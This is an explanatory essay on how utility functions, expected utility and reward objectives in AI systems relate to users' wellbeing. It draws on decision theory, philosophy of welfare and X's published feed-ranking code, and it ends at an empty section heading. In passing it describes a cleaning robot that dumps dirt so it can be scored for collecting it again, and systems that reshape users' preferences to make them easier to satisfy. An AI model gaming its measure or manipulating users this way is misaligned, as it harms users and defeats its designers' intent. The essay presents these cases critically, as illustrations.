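# Utility-based objectives in AI systems and how well they represent users' wellbeing

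## Utility, objectives and wellbeing: the basic concepts

Many AI systems choose what to do by making a number, called the objective, as large as possible. A recommender feed orders posts by the clicks, replies or minutes of watching that its models predict, and developers train chat assistants towards answers that people rated highly. An objective is utility-based when designers treat it as a measure of how good each outcome is. Feed developers can measure what a user does with an item (engagement) and whether the user keeps coming back (retention), but they have no comparable direct measure of wellbeing, which means how well a person's life goes for that person, over time as well as in the moment. They therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Researchers in computer science, economics, philosophy and psychology have studied how well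 such proxies serve the people whose behaviour is measured.

### Agents and performance measures

The vocabulary used here comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, in which Russell and Norvig (2009) define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A robot with cameras and motors is an agent, and so is a program that receives keystrokes and displays things on a screen. Another of their examples is a program that, much like a modern feed, scans news sources, shows the interesting items to its users and sells advertising space.

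The designer supplies a performance measure, a rule that distinguishes good behaviour from bad by scoring the sequence of states the environment passes through. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score highest, given whatever it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. Rationality depends on expected rather than actual results, so a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner did not act irrationally. The definition does not, however, require the performance measure to be a good one.

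Russell and Norvig use a vacuum-cleaning robot to show how easily a measure goes wrong. If the designer scores the robot by the amount of dirt it sucks up in an eight-hour shift, it can do best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better measure gives one point for every clean square at every moment. Their general advice is to score what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Even this better measure can give the same average score to a robot that works at a mediocre level all day and one that cleans furiously and then takes long breaks. Russell and Norvig compare the choice between them to the choice between a humdrum life and one of highs and lows, and leave it to the reader.

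A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It is the agent's internal version of the performance measure, the external standard used to judge its behaviour. Goals alone are too coarse for most tasks. For example, many routes bring a taxi to its destination, but some are faster, safer or cheaper than others. A utility function specifies the trade-off when speed and safety conflict. When no goal is certain to be achieved, it also lets the agent weigh the chance of success against the importance of the goal. If the utility function agrees with the performance measure, an agent that maximises its utility is rational by that measure.

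### Expected utility

An agent seldom knows what its action will lead to, so it needs a way to combine how good an outcome would be with how likely it is. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all possible outcomes, where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes the action and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility.

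The idea is much older than computing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the averaging to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, and the step from money to an inner quantity called utility to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Bernoulli's argument for that step, which uses a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but a pauper might not be able to, even though the odds and prizes are the same for both.

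Suppose an app can send its user a notification, which the user would open with probability 0.3. Opening it is worth +1 to the user, an unwanted interruption is worth −0.5, and sending nothing is worth 0. Sending the notification has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. This is less than 0, so the app should not send it.

Now suppose the app logs only openings. The calculation then leaves out the interruption, so the expected utility of sending is +0.3 and the app sends the notification. Ten such notifications add up to +3 in the company's figures but −0.5 for the user. Better prediction would not help, because the estimated 0.3 probability of opening was already correct. Leaving out the interruption lowers the threshold for sending from a probability of one third to zero.

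The result depends on how far apart the three values are, as well as on their order. If the interruption had a value of −0.4 instead of −0.5, the user would still rank opening above silence and silence above interruption, but the expected value of sending would be 0.3 − 0.28 = +0.02, so the app should send. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about carrying an umbrella, in which two utility functions rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices. To write the objective, a designer therefore needs to know how much more users like one outcome than another, as well as which they prefer.

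### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Where could such numbers come from, and why should anyone's preferences fit them? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered both questions in the 1940s. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities, and set four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
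- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when both options carry the same chance of ending in some third outcome instead.

Transitivity has the simplest defence. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent for each swap to a preferred item and, after three swaps, have the original item and three cents less. Independence is the condition critics most often give up.

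Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Their proof constructs this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the person finds exactly as good. For the notification, the best outcome is a welcome message, the worst is an interruption, and silence lies between them. With the values above, the user is indifferent between silence and a message that has a one-in-three chance of being welcome, so silence has a utility of one third on the new scale. Asking about trade-offs therefore gives the same threshold as before.

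The theorem does not require a person to calculate anything or have a utility function in mind. *Rational decisions*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook's later chapter on the subject, describes the person's behaviour only as "describable as maximization of expected utility". The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the theorem offers no way to compare one person's utility with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if utility measures only preference, Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 have no common scale. A company that adds up clicks over all its users therefore assumes a common scale that the theory does not supply. The theorem's conditions describe how preferences ought to fit together, but expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about what people actually choose in many real situations.

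### Rewards over time

A notification is one decision, but a feed makes thousands of them for the same user, and the early ones affect the later ones. Engineers handle this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The designer specifies a reward r for each step and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

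r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

This is expected utility again. The outcome is now the whole history of what happens, and its utility is the discounted sum.

The discount factor alone can determine whether an action counts as a gain or a loss, even when the harm to the user is the same. For example, a pushy notification might score +1 today but lead the user to delete the app thirty days later, at a loss of 10. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts for 10 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.42, and the total is +0.58. With a factor of 0.99, the loss counts for about 7.4 and the total is −6.4.

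Adding up rewards over time is also an assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow a utility function to depend on the order in which things happen, so it could rate steady improvement above steady decline. A plain sum of daily scores gives the same total for both if the scores are the same but in reverse order. It therefore misses something important when the objective is supposed to represent how a life goes over time.

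### Russell's standard model and the dispute about it

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the approach in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He applies the model well beyond AI, to control theorists minimising cost functions, statisticians minimising expected loss, and economists maximising utility or welfare. Within AI, it covers route-finding, game-playing and reinforcement learning.

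Russell also calls it a mistake. Saying that an intelligent being acts to achieve its objectives makes sense for humans, whose objectives are their own. But a machine's objective is whatever somebody wrote down, and outside artificial settings people are very unlikely to write down what they want completely and correctly. Russell argues that it is therefore not rational to deploy a machine that pursues a fixed objective when that objective may well diverge from what people want. He thinks machines should start out uncertain about human objectives and learn about them from human behaviour.

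In the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) widened the definition of an AI system to include agents that may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people they work for. The introduction uses a self-driving car to show why objectives are hard to specify. "Reach the destination safely" is incomplete because every road carries some risk, and a car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. A complete objective would also have to specify how much risk a faster trip is worth, and how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger. In chess, the rules supply the objective, and in a laboratory, researchers can reset the system and correct a wrong objective. When a system is already in use, a wrong objective causes harm before anyone corrects it, and the harm is greater when the system is more capable.

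Sceptics doubt that researchers ever believed in the standard model. They object that no group of experts promotes it, that people mostly find it a simple way to think about goals in the abstract, and that hardly anyone has defended it. The reply is that nearly all AI algorithms, from search to reinforcement learning, assume some specification of the goal, because that is how people do AI research. Research on human–robot interaction is the usual exception, since people there ran into the problem early. Russell and Norvig support the reply when they concede that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition of their own book stays within the model they criticise. The evidence therefore points to a working habit rather than a doctrine. This does little to weaken Russell's argument, because a wrong specification has the same effects whether or not the person who wrote it believed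 it was complete.

A more basic objection is that intelligence does not require a utility function at all. Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, points out that writers on AI risk often assume a utility maximiser without saying so. The usual arguments show that an agent with preferences can be exploited if it does not maximise expected utility, but they do not show that an agent must have preferences. A programmer can write an algorithm that picks actions without scoring their consequences. Shah still thinks it quite likely that economic pressure will produce goal-directed systems by default. Russell and Norvig give the example of a rational vacuum cleaner that follows a simple rule and represents no utility function. On the other hand, a commenter on Shah's essay observed that even a rock or a screwdriver can be described as a perfect maximiser of something, but that doing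 so is rarely useful.

For feeds and chat assistants, an objective in the narrow sense is the quantity that people build or train a system to maximize. Whether a given product has one depends on how it was engineered.

### From the objective to wellbeing

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. According to hedonism, it is pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to desire or preference theories, it is getting what one wants. According to objective-list theories, it is having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and health, whether or not one wants or enjoys them.

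The word "utility" also has several meanings, which causes much confusion. Classic utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used it to mean pleasure or happiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, while contemporary decision theorists usually mean a measure of preference. An engineer may mean only the number that the code maximises. "The system maximises user utility" can therefore be true in the engineer's sense but false in the other two. Getting from the engineer's number to the user's wellbeing takes three steps, and each can fail even if the other two hold.

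The machine's objective may misrepresent the user's choices, because it is a formula over logged events and the log may be a poor record of them. In the notification example, the app counts openings but doesn't record when a user glances at the screen, gets annoyed and puts the phone face down. These mistakes are the easiest to repair, at least in principle, because the company can record dismissals or notice who turns notifications off.

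Inferring preferences from choices is harder, because people do not reliably choose what they prefer. In Russell's example, someone makes a move that loses a game of chess, and an observer who assumed the player was perfectly rational would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose. People also act within layers of commitments. Someone who opens a notification while writing a report has made a choice, but the log doesn't record the larger plan it interrupted. Russell and Norvig add in *Artificial Intelligence* that people may not have consistent preferences. If they don't, von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions fail, and there is no utility function to recover, however much data the company collects.

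Even if a system knew its user's preferences, it could not simply equate them with the user's wellbeing, because people want many things that do them no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, or who would die to save their child. For this reason, the economist Amartya Sen proposed using three rankings for each person: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both.

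Preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He adds that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell and Norvig warned that an agent must not be able to alter the standard by which its designers judge it. A system that learns from its users' reactions can alter that standard by changing the users. After a year of notifications, a user may really want them. The log then records the user's choices accurately and the choices reflect the user's preferences, but the user's life is no better than before, or is worse.

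## Choosing what the objective should stand for

A designer who wants an objective to track wellbeing has to decide, at least roughly, what wellbeing is, because different philosophical accounts of it call for different data. If a user spends two hours every evening watching a feed of short videos, whether those hours are good for her may depend on how she feels while watching, whether she is getting what she wants, or how the hours affect her sleep, friendships and knowledge of the world. A company that measures only one of these will miss the others when they diverge from it.

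### Pleasant experience

For a hedonist, the objective should stand for how good the user's experience feels, added up over time. The company would have to measure feelings as they occur, for example by asking users at random moments how they feel. Asking afterwards measures their memory of the experience, which can differ from how it felt at the time. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993), people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for thirty seconds more while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of preference-based AI design, cites Kahneman for the general point that people's stated preferences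 about an experience vary with when they are asked.

The best argument for hedonism is that it explains why wellbeing matters to the person who has it. When people explain why a holiday or a promotion was good for someone, they tend to end with how it felt, and pain is bad even for an infant who has no plans and no opinion about its own interests. Hedonism would also let the designer count the misery of a user who feels wretched throughout a video but watches it to the end, which watch time misses.

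The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard counterexample to the view that wellbeing depends only on how life feels in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. The person chooses a lifetime of wonderful experiences in advance and, once inside, believes they are really happening. Nozick thought people had good reason to refuse the machine, because they want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, one life can be better than another that feels exactly the same.

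Hedonists answer that people who refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine may be attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, and many then preferred to stay. This weakens Nozick's evidence but does not show that hedonism is right, since someone who stays for familiar people and projects is still weighing something besides pleasure. The case is also more realistic for software than for most of life. A program that produces the feeling of company scores as well on a hedonist objective as actual company does, for as long as the feeling lasts.

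### Satisfied preferences

A preference account avoids the experience machine objection, because the feeling of friendship does not satisfy a user who wants a real friend. On this account, the objective stands for how far she gets what she wants. If her actual preferences count, the company needs her choices or her answers to questions, and it has plenty of both. If her informed preferences count, the company has to estimate what she would want if she knew more or had thought for longer, because no log contains that information.

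The main argument for serving users' preferences is that it respects them. People differ, they usually know their own circumstances better than a company does, and a designer who serves their preferences doesn't have to decide how they should live. Economists have often taken the same view. A writer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Amartya Sen's work, observed that economists have widely treated people's goals, and how people came to adopt them, as outside their concern.

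Satisfying people's desires may not make them well off if hardship has shaped what they want. Sen's *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) describes the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, who may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they cannot bear to go on wanting more. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in a poor rural part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as something that could change, they felt no anger about it. Judged by whether their desires were satisfied, they were doing tolerably well. The example also counts against hedonism, because resignation can feel peaceful.

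Using informed preferences solves part of this problem. In the simplest model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, a person has stable underlying preferences that she has not fully discovered, and the machine aims to satisfy those. The model handles mistakes well. If a user taps on a headline about a lost relative and finds an advertisement, she did not get what she wanted, and a system with data on where the headline leads can predict her disappointment. The model may also handle some adaptive preferences, when people want little because they do not know what is possible.

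But people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to information. People take up an art to learn to appreciate it, they drift, or they adjust to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones correct the other, so a designer needs some further reason to choose between them. Averaging a person's preferences over time, one of the options Russell raised, still requires the designer to decide how much weight to give the preferences from each period. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that averaging treats the person as a series of moments and leaves out whatever makes those moments one person's life.

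### A list of goods

A designer who accepts an objective list would measure the goods on it directly, such as hours of sleep, time with friends, and whether the user now understands something new. Most of this happens outside the product, so the company would need surveys, sensors or the help of other institutions. A strong argument for the list is that it gives the most natural explanation of the cases that trouble its rivals. On this view, the person in Nozick's tank is badly off because they have no friends and have achieved nothing, and the women in Nussbaum's account are badly off because they lack food and water, whatever they have learned to accept.

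The obvious complaint is that this is paternalistic, because someone has to write the list and the user may not agree with it. Suppose a contented recluse has tried company and doesn't like it. An objective that counts friendship as part of his wellbeing will score his life as deficient, and a system optimizing it will push him toward company to raise the score. Critics find it alienating to think that something could be good for a person who is fully informed about it and still indifferent to it.

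Defenders can believe that friendship would be good for the recluse and also that nobody has the right to press it on him. These claims are harder for an engineer to separate than for a philosopher, because a system that maximises an objective acts on whatever the objective counts. Nussbaum's solution is to list capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and let people decide what they actually do. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Applied to a feed, this approach would measure whether the user can easily stop when she wants to and whether she comes across ways to meet people, but not whether she takes them up. This softens the charge of paternalism, though somebody still chooses which capabilities count.

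### Choices as evidence of welfare

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that if a person's choices are consistent enough, a utility function represents them. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued against reading that function as a measure of how well off each outcome would leave her. That reading can seem natural, and it can make the debate over what the objective should stand for look avoidable. But if utility is defined this way, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility whatever her aims, so a lifelong altruist counts as pursuing her own interest just as a miser does. The claim that people maximise their own welfare is then true by definition and gives no information about how well off they are.

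Sen distinguished two motives for helping others, sympathy and commitment. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act out of sympathy, and success makes you better off. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act out of commitment, and may end up worse off. He also described two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first protests that he would have taken the small one, the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, not because he wanted it.

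Rules of conduct can hide preferences in a similar way. *Conclusion*, Peacock's chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, recounts Sen's point that people who cooperate may satisfy their true preferences better when each follows a moral rule and acts as if she had different preferences. Inferring preferences from their behaviour would then produce a ranking that none of them holds.

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that choices alone don't reveal preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her. Hausman also argues that even correctly identified preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and that they are good evidence only when people choose with their own interests in view and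 are competent, well-informed judges of those interests.

This lets a designer sort behavioural data before she has settled on a theory of wellbeing. A user who turns off notifications after living with them for a month knows what they are like and is deciding for her own benefit, so her choice deserves a lot of weight. A tap on a headline deserves less, because the user doesn't yet know what the article contains. A donation to a stranger's hospital bill may be well informed and still be weak evidence of the donor's own welfare.

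Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey that asks people whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what would please them in the short run, but poor evidence of what they would favour after considering the law and the authors' claims. A company that adds up such answers should know which of the two it wants to measure.

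### Two careers and a pay rise

Even after a designer has chosen a target and can measure it, the objective must give each outcome a single number, so it must rank any two outcomes as equal or one as better than the other. Judgments about what is good may not work this way. The argument that they do not goes back to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has done the most to develop it. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) uses the example of a choice between two careers.

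Call the legal career L and the philosophical career P, and fill in the details so that neither is better than the other as a career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary and call the result L+. L+ is clearly better than L. Is it better than P? Most people who were torn between law and philosophy would say that a small raise does not settle the matter. So there are three judgments:

1. Neither L nor P is better than the other.
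2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than P.

No utility function u can agree with all of them. If neither L nor P gets the higher number, then u(L) = u(P). The second judgment requires u(L+) > u(L). So u(L+) > u(P), which contradicts the third judgment.

These judgments violate completeness, which requires a person to prefer L to P, prefer P to L, or be indifferent between them. Someone who makes these judgments prefers neither option. She is not indifferent either, because by transitivity she would then have to prefer the better-paid legal career to P, which she does not. She could keep completeness by giving up transitivity, but then no utility function would represent her preferences.

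Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and she just can't tell. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems an unlikely explanation. Someone tastes a cup of pungent coffee and a cup of soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on how drinks taste to her. One philosopher objected that her memory of the coffee may have faded by the time she tastes the tea, so Chang uses two dresses hanging side by side instead. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) cites experimental work suggesting that people do judge this way.

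The reply is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, where nobody has that kind of authority over the answer. Chang therefore gives a version of the argument that does not rely on any particular pair. She considers a long series of legal careers that differ only in salary, from one clearly worse than P to one clearly better, and assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Some career in the series must then be neither better nor worse than P. It cannot be exactly as good as P either, because fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

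This resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but Chang argues in her article that vagueness is not the explanation. In a later essay, she agrees with a critic that the small-improvement argument by itself is consistent with vagueness. She thinks the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On her view they can still be compared, and she distinguishes incomparability from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit. No unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement obviously contributes more to a good life.

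A correct score exists for the designer to find only if the user's difficulty in comparing the options comes from ignorance. If the comparison is vague, many scales fit the user's judgments equally well, and choosing one adds a judgment the user hasn't made. If the options are on a par or incomparable, every scale misrepresents them. A system that uses a single score will still rank law above philosophy, or the reverse, perhaps because of a difference in the third decimal place, and it will do so consistently for everyone it advises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system would steer people towards one career before they have formed a preference.

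According to a well-known argument, an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone has no preference between L+ and P, or between P and L. She might swap L+ for P and later P for L, ending up with the worse-paid legal career instead of the better-paid one. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Under this rule, she can swap L+ for P but will then refuse L. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on versions of this answer by Elliott Thornley and by Sami Petersen, and many decision theorists accept that rationality does not require complete preferences. However, the rule requires keeping track of past options, which a formula that scores each option separately does not do.

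### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use incomparability as part of a broader argument against what they call the preferentist approach to AI. They identify four assumptions behind it. The first is that people act roughly so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that expected utility is the standard of rational action for both people and machines. The third is that an AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences, and the fourth is that it serves many people by satisfying their preferences in aggregate. Few researchers state all four, but most methods for training AI systems on human judgments assume at least two.

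Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central objection is that people build their preferences from reasons and from what philosophers call thick concepts, such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. A preference records only that one option came out ahead. If a user chose a film because it was honest about grief, a system that has only her choice as data cannot predict whether she will like a sentimental film on the same subject. They propose to model a decision in three stages instead. The person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other in context, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and finally acts.

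They accept single scores for some tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their mathematics homework, they are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, and a number can summarise the result. The problem arises when a designer uses such a number to score a person's life as a whole. A general assistant should instead be held to a standard of what makes a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant would help a person understand two careers and leave the decision to her, without claiming to know which is better.

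The proposal deals well with hard choices, but it does not get rid of objectives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect developers to train assistants on human judgments of how well they meet the standard, and developers currently usually turn such judgments into a score. The score would measure good assistance, which is narrower and easier to measure than the user's good, but it could still be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and their aim as a research agenda, not a decisive case for any one thesis.

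*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023), a paper for the CEPE conference on computer ethics, raises a more fundamental objection. Expected utility theory is purely instrumental, meaning that it evaluates an agent's means but not its ends. A machine that finds elaborate and efficient means to a pointless end therefore counts as intelligent under the standard model. Wright and Sparks consider Russell's proposal, that machines should work out what people want, an improvement, but the machine would still count as intelligent under it if people happened to want the pointless end. They want machines that can reflect on which ends are worth pursuing and respond to good reasons for adopting them. They do not ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never have.

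Their diagnosis is sound, since satisfying adaptive preferences, however skillfully, would not help Nussbaum's women get clean water. But their remedy brings back the charge of paternalism in a stronger form, because a machine now writes the list. Its judgment about ends may be mistaken, and a user who disagrees would want a way to overrule it. Wright and Sparks reply in part that a machine responsive to reasons would also have a principled basis for being uncertain about people's ends, whereas they consider the uncertainty in Russell's account ad hoc.

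### Preferences over complete futures

A defender of utility functions can reply that these critics take too narrow a view of what such functions cover. Russell defines a person's objectives as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A complete future contains everything that will ever happen, including promises kept, friendships, the order in which good and bad years come, and how other people fare. On this reading, a utility function can account for many things it seems to leave out, such as the value of a life that forms a coherent story, because they are features of the futures it ranks.

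Allowing a utility function to take any form answers the complaint that utility is too crude to describe what people value, but it makes utility much harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Without limits on the function's form, the purchases are as consistent with a liking for apples as with a function that assigns one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to every other.

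Defining preferences over complete futures doesn't help with the two careers either, because a life in law and a life in philosophy are already complete futures. Russell might say that the machine should remain uncertain about which the person prefers and wait for evidence, which works if evidence can arrive. But he also points out that when uncertainty about the objective can never be resolved, the machine's problem is equivalent to one with a fixed, average objective. If the person has no preference to discover, an uncertain machine that must act will therefore rank the careers by an average of guesses. Using informed preferences doesn't solve this problem, since the woman with the coffee and the tea already has all the information she needs.

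### When a single reward is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is reinforcement learning's version of the claim that one number suffices. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals this is true of. It treats a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries among histories.

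Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions already guarantee a reward of some kind. At each step, pay the system the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Such a reward can depend on everything that has ever happened, however, and few systems can remember that much. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, and prove that a goal meets all five if and only if its utility has the form

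u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is a reward that depends on that step alone, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. The fifth condition amounts to saying that for any two continuations A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier experience can thus shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it.

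A reward that depends only on the time of day and the item shown cannot represent some ordinary preferences, such as a preference for variety. Suppose a user wants a feed to show news in the morning and music in the evening, or the other way round, but not the same thing twice. If the morning rewards are n₁ for news and m₁ for music, and the evening rewards are n₂ and m₂, the two varied days earn n₁ + m₂ and m₁ + n₂. The two monotonous days earn n₁ + n₂ and m₁ + m₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two varied days cannot both earn more than both monotonous days.

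The example adapts a counterexample from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proved that a reward based only on the current situation cannot express some tasks. The paper also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether such a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct it. This case is easy to fix by including what the user saw that morning in the description of the evening, so that the reward can favour variety. Similarly, a reward can favour keeping a promise only if the system has a record that someone made it.

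The theorem also covers the usual commercial situation, in which the preferences belong to a designer and the system only receives the rewards. In that case, the theorem applies to the designer's preferences over histories of what the designer observes. If the company never observes whether its users sleep or see their friends, it can't distinguish two histories that differ only in those respects, and no reward can differ between them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward can represent users' wellbeing, even if the company's preferences are perfectly consistent.

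A company might naturally want as much engagement as possible, provided that average wellbeing does not fall below zero on some scale. The theorem does not cover this objective. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint like this can violate independence. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

| Policy | Average engagement | Average wellbeing | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
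| A | 2 | 0 | yes |
| B | 5 | −1 | no |
| C | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 3 | 0 | yes |

The company prefers A to B because B falls below the floor set by the rule. Under independence, it should still prefer A when each option is mixed with a 50% chance of C. But mixing in C brings B up to the floor, and the mixture with B has more engagement, so the company now prefers that mixture. This violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's preferences.

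One may take this as a criticism of the goal. A floor on the average allows a harmful evening as long as a good one offsets it, and a company that cares about each user might decide that this is unacceptable. Applying the floor to every outcome, so that no amount of engagement can compensate for a breach, removes this reversal but violates continuity, because no gamble with even a tiny chance of a breach is then as good as a safe option. Engineers who think such floors are sensible will conclude that the conditions are at fault. Bowling and colleagues say only which conditions the goal violates.

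Completeness remains the hardest of the five to meet. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how anyone would value a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale, and advise researchers to be aware of what they give up when they write down a reward. Designers can leave some pairs of options unranked by keeping a separate score for each good or giving each option a range of values. But a feed still has to put something at the top of the screen. If its designers cannot find out how many minutes of enjoyable watching would make up for an hour of lost sleep, any figure they write into the code will reflect their own judgment.

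## Building the objective of a recommender feed

On most large platforms, a model predicts what the user will do with each post, and developers assign a weight to each predicted action. The feed multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds the results to get a ranking score, and orders posts by that score. X (formerly Twitter) has published both its code and its weights, so its "For You" feed is the best-documented example of how a company builds this kind of objective.

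### From thousands of posts to one screen

According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May, when a user opens the feed, the system first fetches her recent activity and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search through everyone else's posts. For the search, a model turns her history into one list of numbers and each post into another. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

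Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted. They remove these posts even if she is very likely to reply to them.

Next, a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 predicts how likely she is to take each of 15 actions with each remaining post:

- like, reply to, repost, quote or share it
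- click on it, open the author's profile, watch its video, expand its photo or linger over it
- follow the author
- mark it "not interested", block or mute the author, or report it

X says that it has removed every hand-written feature from the system and left the model to learn relevance from what users did before. The engineers' own judgment about what is good for the feed now enters mainly through the filters, the weights and a few adjustments. The weights turn the predictions into a score:

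score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Each weight wᵢ multiplies the predicted probability of one action, and the score is the sum of these products. Actions such as liking and sharing have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

The network scores each post without looking at the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. But these scores cannot reflect how tiresome five posts in a row by the same author are. The same problem arises with the user who wanted news and music on the same day in either order. X deals with it by adjusting scores after the sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the code X released in August 2026, reports that an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where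 k is the number of the author's posts already counted, so the share never falls below a quarter. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose another quarter of their score. A further step trades score against variety among the top 150 or so posts.

Such discounts only make sense for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by 0.625 would raise it. This is presumably why the code first squeezes all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. The system then sorts the posts and selects 50 of the few thousand it started with. Final filters remove spam, gore and deleted posts. The user receives 35 posts, though the software that places advertisements may still reorder them.

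### The score as an expected utility

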